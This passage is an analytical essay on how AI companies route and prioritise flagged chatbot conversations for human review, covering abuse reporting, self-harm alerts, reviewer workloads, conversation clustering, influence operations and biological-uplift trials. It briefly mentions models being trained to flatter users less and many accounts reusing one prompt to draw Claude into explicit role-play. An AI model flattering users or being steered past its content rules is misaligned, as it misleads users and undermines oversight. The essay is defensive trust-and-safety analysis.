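Child sexual abuse material has the most clearly defined route. OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection charity, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic send reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement.

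OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records that the company made 126,597 of these reports between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI says it may report the same user or image more than once and that its totals include supplemental reports, so the number of reports is not a count of offenders or separate images.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports for the same six months. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced another 2,018. Only 193, about one a day, concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

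Those 193 reports probably needed the most careful reading, since no fingerprint can show that an adult is grooming a child. They are also the most likely to involve a child someone could still protect. A reviewer who read reports in order of the software's confidence would tend to reach them last, after thousands of near-certain matches with old images.

In a 2025 post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*, OpenAI said that it sent the conversations of users planning to harm others to "specialized pipelines", where a small team read them and could ban accounts. OpenAI's April 2026 account doesn't mention separate pipelines, but it singles out possible violence when describing what reviewers look for.

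Self-harm needs different treatment, because the user in danger may have broken no rule and a ban would not make them safer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative as a trusted contact. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and encourages the user to contact them first. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. The trusted contact gets a notification only if the team finds a serious safety concern, and the notification doesn't include the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

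None of the four companies has published a comparable route for conversations about weapons. OpenAI prohibits weapons development but describes no special queue for it. Before releasing a model, Anthropic works with governments and private companies to test its uplift, which is how much the model's help adds to what somebody could already do, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those tests help Anthropic judge whether its safeguards are strong enough, but they don't determine how quickly a person reads a flagged conversation about nerve agents.

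A company also has to look for a kind of harm before it can decide where to send conversations that involve it. OpenAI's investigators once searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A better ranking would not have helped users in distress then, because few of their conversations would have been in the queue.

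### Enforcement, quality rating and appeals

An AI company may also have people read private chats for purposes other than finding danger. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The ratings help train the model, for instance to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors may see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

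Anthropic also confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. Fortune (2025), reporting on Meta's use of contractors, called the practice common in the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, asks who has to tell users in Europe about it.

Quality raters and safety reviewers need different conversations. Raters need to read many ordinary chats so that the company can improve its answers about tax, recipes and heartbreak. Safety reviewers need the few chats that might lead to harm, and access to the account so that the user can be banned. Raters may come across a threat by chance, but without a username they would have to pass it to someone who could find the sender. A count of safety reviewers should therefore exclude the hundreds of contractors on Project Lily.

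Banned users choose the cases in another queue by filing appeals. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the same period, so successful appeals amounted to less than 0.4% of bans.

That doesn't mean that 99.6% of the bans were correct. Someone who runs 500 spam accounts may not bother to appeal, but an innocent person may also switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. Appeals can tell a company something about its precision by revealing some false positives, but they can't measure its recall, because dangerous users whom the software missed have no ban to appeal.

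The number of bans has grown quickly. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's January 2026 update gives 1.45 million for the second half. The 11.4 million in the following six months is about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken more than 1,300 people working eight hours a day, every day. Software almost certainly made most of these decisions. Some may have needed little judgement, since Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries where it isn't offered.

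### How much there would be to read

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that these shares came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

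Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes per person to read the flagged messages, look at the surrounding conversation and record a decision. That is quick for a chat that may have gone on for weeks. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, the reviewer could review 48 people's chats, or 240 in a five-day week.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Full-time reviewers needed |
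|---|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 5,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | about 2,300 |

OpenAI would have needed between 5,000 and 7,300 reviewers for these two groups alone, depending on how much the groups overlap. OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

These are estimates of how many people show the signs, not how many flags the software raises, so the queue could be much shorter if the software flags only the most alarming conversations. OpenAI also relies heavily on ChatGPT to respond well and point people to helplines, which it can do immediately and without a reviewer.

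The queue could also be much longer, because software that looks for something rare will flag many people by mistake. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 1.08 million real cases and add about 8 million false ones, so about 12% of the flagged users would be real cases. Reading them all at the same pace would take nearly 38,000 people.

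A company could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false flags, but it would miss more people in danger. It could have a second model check the flags, as Microsoft does, but that model would make mistakes too. Having two people read every difficult case would catch some human errors but double the work. Even experts need a second opinion, since clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations were desirable.

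Child-safety reports are a much smaller load. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in six months, or about 700 a day. Fifteen people working every day could read that many at ten minutes each. Many would take far less time because a hash match needs little interpretation. The total excludes any flags that turned out to be mistaken, so people may have had to consider more cases.

### What the companies have not published

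None of the four companies has said whether it ranks cases within a category. A reviewer with 300 flagged threats might start with the oldest, the newest, the one with the highest score or the one that names a victim. Microsoft could use its factors to rank cases, but it has not given their weights or said that people read the highest scores first.

The number of safety reviewers is not public either. OpenAI refers to "a small team" for self-harm notifications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. The load calculation makes that easy to believe, since even a team of 200 spending ten minutes on each case could read only 48,000 cases a week.

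OpenAI plans to encrypt messages so that nobody but the user can read them, not even OpenAI, and to build fully automated systems to detect safety problems. It says that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might then reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". The software's first decision would matter even more than it does now, because if it wrongly judged a case to be minor, no person could correct the mistake.

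Information about waiting times is almost as scarce. OpenAI aims to review self-harm notifications in under an hour, but it hasn't published how often it succeeds, and it gives no target for threats against other people. So when a company acts too late, outsiders can't tell whether its software missed the warning signs or flagged them in time but nobody read the case soon enough. Better detection would fix missed warnings, but it could make the delays worse by adding cases to the queue.

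## Does likelihood of spread matter for an answer only one person sees?

Most of the points FABLE gives for likelihood of spread assume that someone has posted something in public. The table sorts the 15 questions by whether a reviewer could sensibly ask them about an answer that has never left a chat.

| Part of the questionnaire | Needs a public post | Could apply to a private answer |
|---|---|---|
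| Who is spreading it (3 questions) | A poster with a broad reach; a known repeat spreader; coordinated activity | None |
| Where it is spreading (4) | Public access; a popular platform; several platforms; tools such as resharing and recommendations | None |
| The message itself (8) | An appeal to the audience's interest in sharing it; a direct call to share it; hashtags | A striking tone; a memorable format, such as an image; a sense of novelty; a claim that is hard to disprove; a link to current news |

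Ten of the 15 questions apply only to public posts. A reviewer could answer the other five about a private chat, but they are in the questionnaire because they help predict whether people will share a message. If a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the chatbot wrongly says yes, the user could suffer serious bleeding. But the answer scores zero for spread because it is plainly worded, has no picture, isn't news and is easy to disprove. A vivid cartoon about this morning's headlines could score three, even if the user never shows it to anyone.

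Subtracting "don't know" answers, which is optional, can make this worse because Sehat and colleagues put "not applicable" in the same column. A reviewer who marked all ten public-post questions "not applicable" would give the warfarin answer a spread score of minus ten. Answering "no" to each would avoid the penalty. The short version of the questionnaire doesn't help either, since both of its spread questions concern the poster.

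Two of the ten do have rough equivalents in a chatbot company's records. An account with earlier violations resembles a repeat spreader, and matching requests from many accounts can reveal coordination. But both describe the chatbot's users, not how many people an answer might hurt.

### What fact-checkers learn from reach

Fact-checkers use reach to estimate how many people a claim could harm. A South African interviewee told Sehat and colleagues that when many people are likely to act on a claim, "even a small harm can get amplified". Expected harm is roughly the number of people exposed, times the chance that each acts on the claim, times the harm to each person who does.

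Fact-checkers also use spread to judge whether the harm is growing. One in South America wanted a tool that would show whether a claim was starting to go viral, past its peak or already fading. Two claims with 100,000 views each may deserve different treatment if one got most of its views last month and the other got most of them this morning.

Fact-checkers can also have reason to leave a low-reach claim alone, because checking it could publicise it. That reason doesn't apply to a private answer, since a company can ban a user or correct its model without publicising the falsehood.

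An AI reviewer still needs to know how many people are at risk and whether the number is rising, but a private chat has no views or shares to count.

### When many users get the same wrong answer

The warfarin answer has one reader in each chat, but many people may ask the same question. Recurrence, or how often a model gives the same harmful answer to different users, is the closest substitute for a count of people exposed.

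A company could estimate how far a wrong answer spreads by multiplying the number of people who ask the question by the share who get the wrong answer. In an invented example, if 20,000 people a week ask about ibuprofen and warfarin and the model is wrong 2% of the time, 400 people a week get dangerous advice. A reviewer who opens one flagged chat sees only one of those 400 cases.

The error rate is the harder number to find. If testers ask the model the question 200 times and get four wrong answers, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or roughly 100 to 1,000 people a week. Even if all 200 answers were correct, the error rate could still be up to about 1.5%, or 300 people a week. Testers would also have to vary how they ask, because real users mention other medicines, misspell the names or ask at the end of a long conversation about something else.

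A rumour usually takes time to build up because it passes from person to person, but a new version of a model can start giving a wrong answer to everyone who asks on the day of its release. The number of people asking can also jump, for instance after a celebrity mentions a drug. A company would therefore need to track how often the model gives the wrong answer and how many people ask, and compare both figures before and after each release. Since all the answers come from one model, one correction can protect everyone who asks later, which makes the problem easier to fix.

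### Grouping conversations without reading them

A company can count how many people ask about something without having staff read their chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model first summarises one feature of each conversation, such as its topic, leaving out private details. Software then converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. Another model writes a title and short description for each group. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any whose description still reveals something private.

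In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a company could afford to repeat the count often.

Anthropic relaxes some privacy rules when it uses Clio for safety. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

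A group of 5,000 chats about warfarin and painkillers would show how many people asked, but not how many received the wrong answer. To measure recurrence, a model would have to assess the answers as well as the topics. Clio can do something similar. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged conversations in that group. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

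Because of these exceptions, a company that ranked problems by the number of flags could put them in the wrong order. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, but only 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. At those rates, 300 flags would represent 500 conversations of the first kind and nearly 1,000 of the second.

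*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming that the user was the target of an elaborate plot. Fewer than one in 1,000 showed severe potential for this. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have 50,000 such cases weekly.

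Sharma and colleagues also looked for growth in conversations that users had given feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases of this and related problems appeared to become more common, especially after May 2025. They couldn't establish why. New models arrived at about that time, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. A rise in a recurrence count can be ambiguous in the same way, so a reviewer would want to know whether the sample had stayed the same before treating the rise as an emergency.

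Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers in an August 2026 pilot. Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack the system's privacy, and they failed to identify any users. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that informal, layered protections like these can still leak private details from a person's chat. The study used a local copy of Clio and invented medical conversations.

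Newer methods offer a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. *Urania* (2025) describes groups of conversations using only keywords that many of them share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) produces protected statistics about the whole collection, then uses a language model to put them into words. Either approach could suit a count of common wrong answers, because no individual user matters to the result.

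### Estimating spread on WhatsApp

Fact-checkers also sometimes have to work without view counts. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and nobody outside can see how many people have received a rumour.

One partial solution is to join public groups, which anyone can enter. Factchequeado (2026) reports that researchers can then read the messages and see the senders' phone area codes without learning who they are, and that DDIA, a research organisation, monitors thousands of these groups. Researchers still cannot see family chats and other closed groups.

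Another is a tipline, a WhatsApp number to which people forward messages they want checked. The number of people who submit a message can then stand in for its spread. In *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works by comparing 157,995 messages sent to a tipline around India's 2019 election with messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups.

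Of the images shared at least 100 times in the groups, 67% had also reached the tipline, compared with 23% of equally popular text messages. Among the most-shared tenth of images that appeared in both places, about 80% reached the tipline first. Half of the submissions for a typical claim arrived within about five hours. A tipline can therefore give fact-checkers an early ranking of popular images, but it misses most popular texts.

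The number of messages can be misleading. Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, studied 49,422 submissions from 14,959 people to three tiplines. When they grouped similar items, the largest group was 858 messages thanking the fact-checkers. The most-submitted false claim, in a video sent 210 times, was that votes wouldn't count if people pressed the confirm button too quickly. Since 5% of users sent 41% of the distinct items, it is safer to count the people who submit a claim than the submissions.

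Hale and colleagues also compared the tiplines with a chatbot run by Brazil's election authority. For items that reached both, submission counts correlated at 0.67 for videos, 0.55 for images and 0.32 for texts. This is reasonable evidence that submission counts reflect how popular a video is, and weaker evidence for text.

Each tipline also has its own audience. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) examined 580 claims that 451 people sent to members of a group of six fact-checking organisations. None of them had sent claims to more than one organisation. A rumour that looks rare on one tipline may be circulating among people who use another tipline or none at all.

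WhatsApp marks messages that have been forwarded five or more times, which gives fact-checkers a further clue. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es found that 78.72% of the marked messages it investigated in March 2021 were false (*Disinformation on WhatsApp*, 2021). This probably overstates the rate for marked messages in general, because its journalists investigated only those they thought worth checking. *以創新方式對抗不實訊息 《Maldita.es》聊天機器人拿下歐洲記者大獎*, from Taiwan FactCheck Center, reports that eight of the ten most-reported rumours were also in the top ten when Maldita.es counted only marked messages. The two rankings support each other, although both depend on what the same people chose to send in.

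### Why chatbot users send few tips

A tipline would work less well for chatbot answers than for WhatsApp messages. People forward a WhatsApp message because they doubt it, whereas a chatbot user has asked for the answer and may have no reason to suspect a confidently worded mistake. Some users also like risky answers. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Someone who wanted help with a crime is unlikely to report the chatbot for providing it.

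Many people can also report the same WhatsApp message. If one reader in 1,000 submits a doubtful message, a message seen by 5,000 people will produce about five tips, often with identical text. A chatbot that gives 5,000 people the same wrong answer might also produce five reports, but each answer would be worded differently, and the company would have to recognise that they contained the same mistake. An answer given to one person will almost certainly produce no reports.

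Another difficulty is that a short question to a chatbot shows what somebody wants to know, but not which false claim prompted it. Messages to the Brazilian election authority's chatbot averaged 35 characters and looked more like searches, while text messages to the fact-checkers' tiplines averaged 637 characters and many were forwarded rumours. The chatbot's most common query was "ballot security" and its variations, with 7,211 messages, partly because the chatbot had offered the phrase as an example.

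Chatbot companies need tips less than fact-checkers do, because they usually store the conversations and can group them directly. OpenAI would lose some of that advantage if it went ahead with its plan to encrypt chats. User reports would then become more useful, though most users who received a bad answer would never send one.

### Drafts that users mean to publish

A user may ask a chatbot for a social media post, a fake news article or an image in order to publish it. Other people may then see the output soon after it is generated, so FABLE's questions about platforms and followers become relevant again.

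OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, gives a detailed example. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. Their operators wrote prompts in Russian and generated comments, mostly in English, for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community". Its website claimed to be based in Israel and ranked countries by their "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia.

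One operator also generated German-language posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck") that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at audiences in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. ChatGPT did not write the articles on the institute's website. Of 36 that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

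The audience was small. Typical posts got few views and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far influence campaigns spread. That category covers campaigns that run on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real people outside the operation.

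This campaign would still score high on FABLE's spread questions. It would get at least five of the seven points for who was spreading the content and where, because it was coordinated and public and used several popular platforms with resharing tools. Those points reflect the opportunity to spread, but the low view counts show that few people saw the content. An earlier Russia-linked operation that used OpenAI's models to make images also had a small audience. OpenAI (2025) found that the operation's main Africa-focused account on X had only 172 followers.

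OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it finds, so these cases can't show that campaigns using AI usually fail. They do show why a reviewer should keep a user's plans separate from the results. Before the posts are published, the reviewer can judge likely spread only by the intended audience. Afterward, investigators can look up how many people saw the posts, as a fact-checker would, and revise the priority.

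The reviewer also has to recognise that a draft is meant for publication, which can be difficult when it is just a paragraph of political opinion. In the August case, the operators had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian, and that instruction is much more revealing than the comments themselves. But planning to publish something isn't suspicious in itself, since a bakery may ask for 50 Instagram captions and hope that thousands of people see them. The spread questions apply to those captions because they are for Instagram, but that doesn't mean the captions could harm anyone.

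### Files and programs that can be used again

An output can also affect many people without having many readers. If a chatbot writes a program that sends fraudulent emails, one user can use it to email 50,000 addresses, and the victims never see the program. For this kind of output, a reviewer would want to know whether it works without further help from the chatbot, whether others could copy it, and how many people a single copy could affect.

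OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT both to write social media content and to get code for logging in and managing interactions across several platforms. A spread score based on the posts would not account for the code, which could help the operators publish far more than they had asked ChatGPT to write. The code could keep working after OpenAI banned the accounts, so finding it early may be more useful than finding any one post.

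Prompts can spread too. Tamkin and colleagues report that many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic could find copies of that prompt in its own records, but it cannot see when a user saves a program to a laptop and passes it to a friend.

Reuse is therefore harder to measure than recurrence, and reviewers would often have to rely on what the output is capable of. They could then overrate ordinary code, because almost any program can be copied, including one that renames photos. The possibility of reuse should raise a case's priority only if the program could do damage.

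### One user planning violence

The Florida analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend would have scored close to zero on all of these measures. He wasn't drafting a post or writing a program, and the attack he described needed only one person, as did the Pizzagate attack in *Fact checking what matters*.

FABLE counts the people who see a message, which works reasonably well for a false cancer cure because the readers are also the likely victims. In a conversation about violence, the two groups can be completely different. A user asking when a stadium is fullest is the only reader of the answer, but thousands of other people could be at risk. The number of potential victims belongs in an assessment of severity because reach may not reflect it.

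Grouping conversations won't reliably find such a user either. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for identifying a single example of extreme misuse. Differential privacy imposes this limitation deliberately. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If the number ε (epsilon) is 1, that factor is about 2.7. A system that hides each person's data this well can't be expected to identify one dangerous user.

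Reviewers could reasonably move a mild error up the queue because it is common, or a propaganda draft because it is meant for a wider audience. They shouldn't move a threat down because only one person has seen it, as a formula that multiplied harm by views would tend to do. Fact-checkers also use spread to judge whether harm is growing. When only one person sees an answer, reviewers need other evidence for that, such as the end-of-month deadline the analyst had set himself.

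## Does actionability carry over when the user asked for the answer?

FABLE's actionability questions cover deadlines, so the Florida analyst's deadline would earn a point. But the deadline was in his message, not in ChatGPT's reply. Fact-checkers usually score messages that readers didn't ask for, whereas a chatbot user asked for the answer and may have decided what to do before typing the first question.

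### Three meanings of "actionable"

In FABLE, a message is actionable if it urges people towards harm. An answer can also be actionable because it makes harm easier to carry out, which AI safety researchers call uplift. And a reviewer might call a case actionable because there is something useful to do about it, such as banning the user or warning a possible victim. A case can be highly actionable in any one of these senses and barely actionable in the other two.

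Suppose a user playing a fantasy game has the chatbot speak as a warlord, who orders the player to burn down the village tonight. The answer urges violence throughout, but it gives no information about how to commit it, and the village is fictional, so it needs no protection from a reviewer.

Another user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen and gets an accurate, even-toned answer. The answer contains no call to action, but it may add a lot to what the user can do. If that user signed up with a throwaway email address, saved the answer and never came back, a reviewer who opens the case a week later can do very little about it.

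Another user writes that he is leaving for his brother's house at six with a baseball bat. The chatbot refuses to help and suggests that he call a friend. Its reply doesn't encourage harm or make it easier, but the reviewer knows of a likely victim and has perhaps an hour to act.

### FABLE's nine questions, asked about a chat

Sehat and colleagues mark three of the nine actionability questions, with asterisks here, for use when a checker needs a quick assessment.

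| What the question covers | Where a reviewer would look in a chat |
|---|---|
| An explicit call to action* | The answer |
| Coordination, such as dates, times or plans for follow-up* | The user's messages |
| A name, address or workplace that could expose somebody to harm* | The user's messages, or the answer if the chatbot looked the person up |
| An urgent tone or time limit | The user's messages |
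| Threats of violence | The user's messages |
| Blame or hatred aimed at a group that the audience has harmed in the past | The user's messages |
| A sense of injustice or moral outrage | The user's messages, often as a personal grievance |
| An audience with a recent history of harmful acts | The account's earlier conversations |
| Similarity to other actionable messages | Other conversations, on the same account or elsewhere |

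Most of the questions still make sense if the reviewer asks them about the user. The analyst's messages would earn at least four points, for the time limit, the threat, the plan to wait with flowers, and the gym car park where he could find her. A team that scored only the model's outputs could have missed all four.

The question about calls to action transfers worst, although it comes first on the list. Dangerous instructions rarely contain a call to action, because the reader has already asked how to do the thing. A calm and correct guide to making a nerve agent could score zero out of nine. A fundraising email that asks people to come to the town hall at ten on Saturday, before the council closes the children's ward, would score four, with one point each for its call to action, its time and place, its urgency and its outrage. Chatbots probably write many emails like that.

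FABLE's questions have a similar gap for public posts, because they mostly measure whether a message's wording urges action, not what people might do after reading it. Sehat and colleagues thought their vaccine and fertility example was unlikely to score high on actionability, since it contained no call to action and no attempt at coordination. A checker who counted refusing the vaccine as the action would rate it much higher.

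### Who brings the intention

For a false post to cause an attack, someone has to read it, decide to act and be able to act. The post mainly affects the decision. Before "Pizzagate" spread, the man who attacked the restaurant had no reason to go near it. A chatbot user who asks how to hurt somebody may have already decided to do it, in which case the answer matters mainly for what it adds to the user's ability.

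As a rough formula, the harm that an answer adds is

P(the user means harm) × [P(success with the answer) − P(success without it)] × severity.

The middle term is the uplift. Suppose one in 100 people who ask a certain question means harm, but the answer is common knowledge and doesn't change their chance of success. Then the answer adds no successful attacks, however many of them mean harm. If only one in 10,000 means harm but the answer raises their chance of success from 1% to 6%, it adds five successful attacks per million people who ask.

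The formula measures what the answer contributes, not how dangerous the user is. A man who owns a gun and knows where his former girlfriend parks needs no help from a chatbot, so the uplift is zero even though the danger is high. A reviewer therefore has to judge the user's intent, what the user could already do, and what the answer added. The first two may be enough for a case to deserve attention.

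Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, lists similar factors for Claude to consider when deciding whether to help with a request. They include how likely harm is given the plausible reasons for asking, whether the information is already freely available, and how severe and reversible the harm would be. Claude has to weigh these before it answers, but someone reviewing the case later can also see what the user said next.

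Intent is often the hardest of the three to judge, partly because the evidence may be in another conversation. A user might write about hating a colleague on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about poisons in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI has developed what it calls safety summaries for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations, so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. A reviewer would need the same notes to connect Thursday's question to Monday's chat.

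### What the uplift experiments found

Uplift is easier to measure than intent, at least for groups of people. Researchers give similar people the same task, let some use AI, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. AI that gives bad advice can leave people worse off than a search engine would.

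The largest public trial in a physical laboratory had 153 participants, nearly all with little experience in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

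The trial found no apparent uplift, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed one. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

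The weak result may be partly due to the models' errors. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the chats and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Another possible explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation.

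Their clearest evidence comes from a task in which 12 people with AI succeeded. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, but the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen the right materials, which made it look as if most of them had then failed in the lab. The success rate for the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Nobody can know how the others would have done with better advice. However, they could have worked out the right materials entirely on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

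AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried, although the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

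This study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to one condition, and a few found some of the questions online. The figures of 1.4 and 4.16 aren't directly comparable, since one concerns finished laboratory tasks and the other correct answers.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon researchers Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional attackers in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each was written. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically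 significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' estimates of what would have happened.

### What the experiments mean for a ranking

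Reviewers can't run a trial for every flagged chat, but Gupta and colleagues provide good evidence against judging by how expert the answer looks instead. Experts judged that 69% of the chemical plans written with AI and 68% of the radiological ones contained expert-level instruction, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. An excellent answer can add little if the user could have found something nearly as good with a search engine.

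Knowing how far the user has got is more useful. The laboratory trial suggests that AI mainly helps people through the intermediate steps, so a user who asks why yesterday's attempt failed deserves more attention than one who asks how the process works in general. Whether the user arrived with a plan may also matter. In the Amazon study, help with writing a plan and help with improving one sometimes had opposite effects, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a user who pastes in a finished plan gained as much, or as little, as one who started from nothing.

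The user's own expertise is harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. But they are also the most likely to have an innocent reason to ask. A reviewer who considers only the greater likely uplift, or only the lower likelihood of malice, will therefore misrank users such as microbiology students.

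Novices aren't safe to ignore either. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience to stop people. The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old, so a review team that decided in 2025 that novices gain nothing from AI should check whether that still holds.

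Uplift also depends on what the user could have used instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices using the AI company's new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial was small and its results weren't statistically significant. The comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether releasing one more model would add to the danger, but less sense for a review queue. If five chatbots would all give the same dangerous answer, each company could say that its own adds nothing, and none of them would look at the user who asked.

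Large ratios can be misleading too. AI that raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies it by five but adds only 0.4 percentage points. In the laboratory trial, AI users' success rate at growing cells was 68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the others. That is only about 1.25 times as high, but the difference is 13.5 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. An attacker also needs more than skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

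All this supports sorting answers into a few rough bands of uplift, but not scoring them out of 100. A reviewer could separate answers that repeat a product label from those that combine scattered expert knowledge and those that fix a problem in the user's own attempt. Even a small uplift can justify a high place in the queue if the possible harm is mass casualties.

### Four cases

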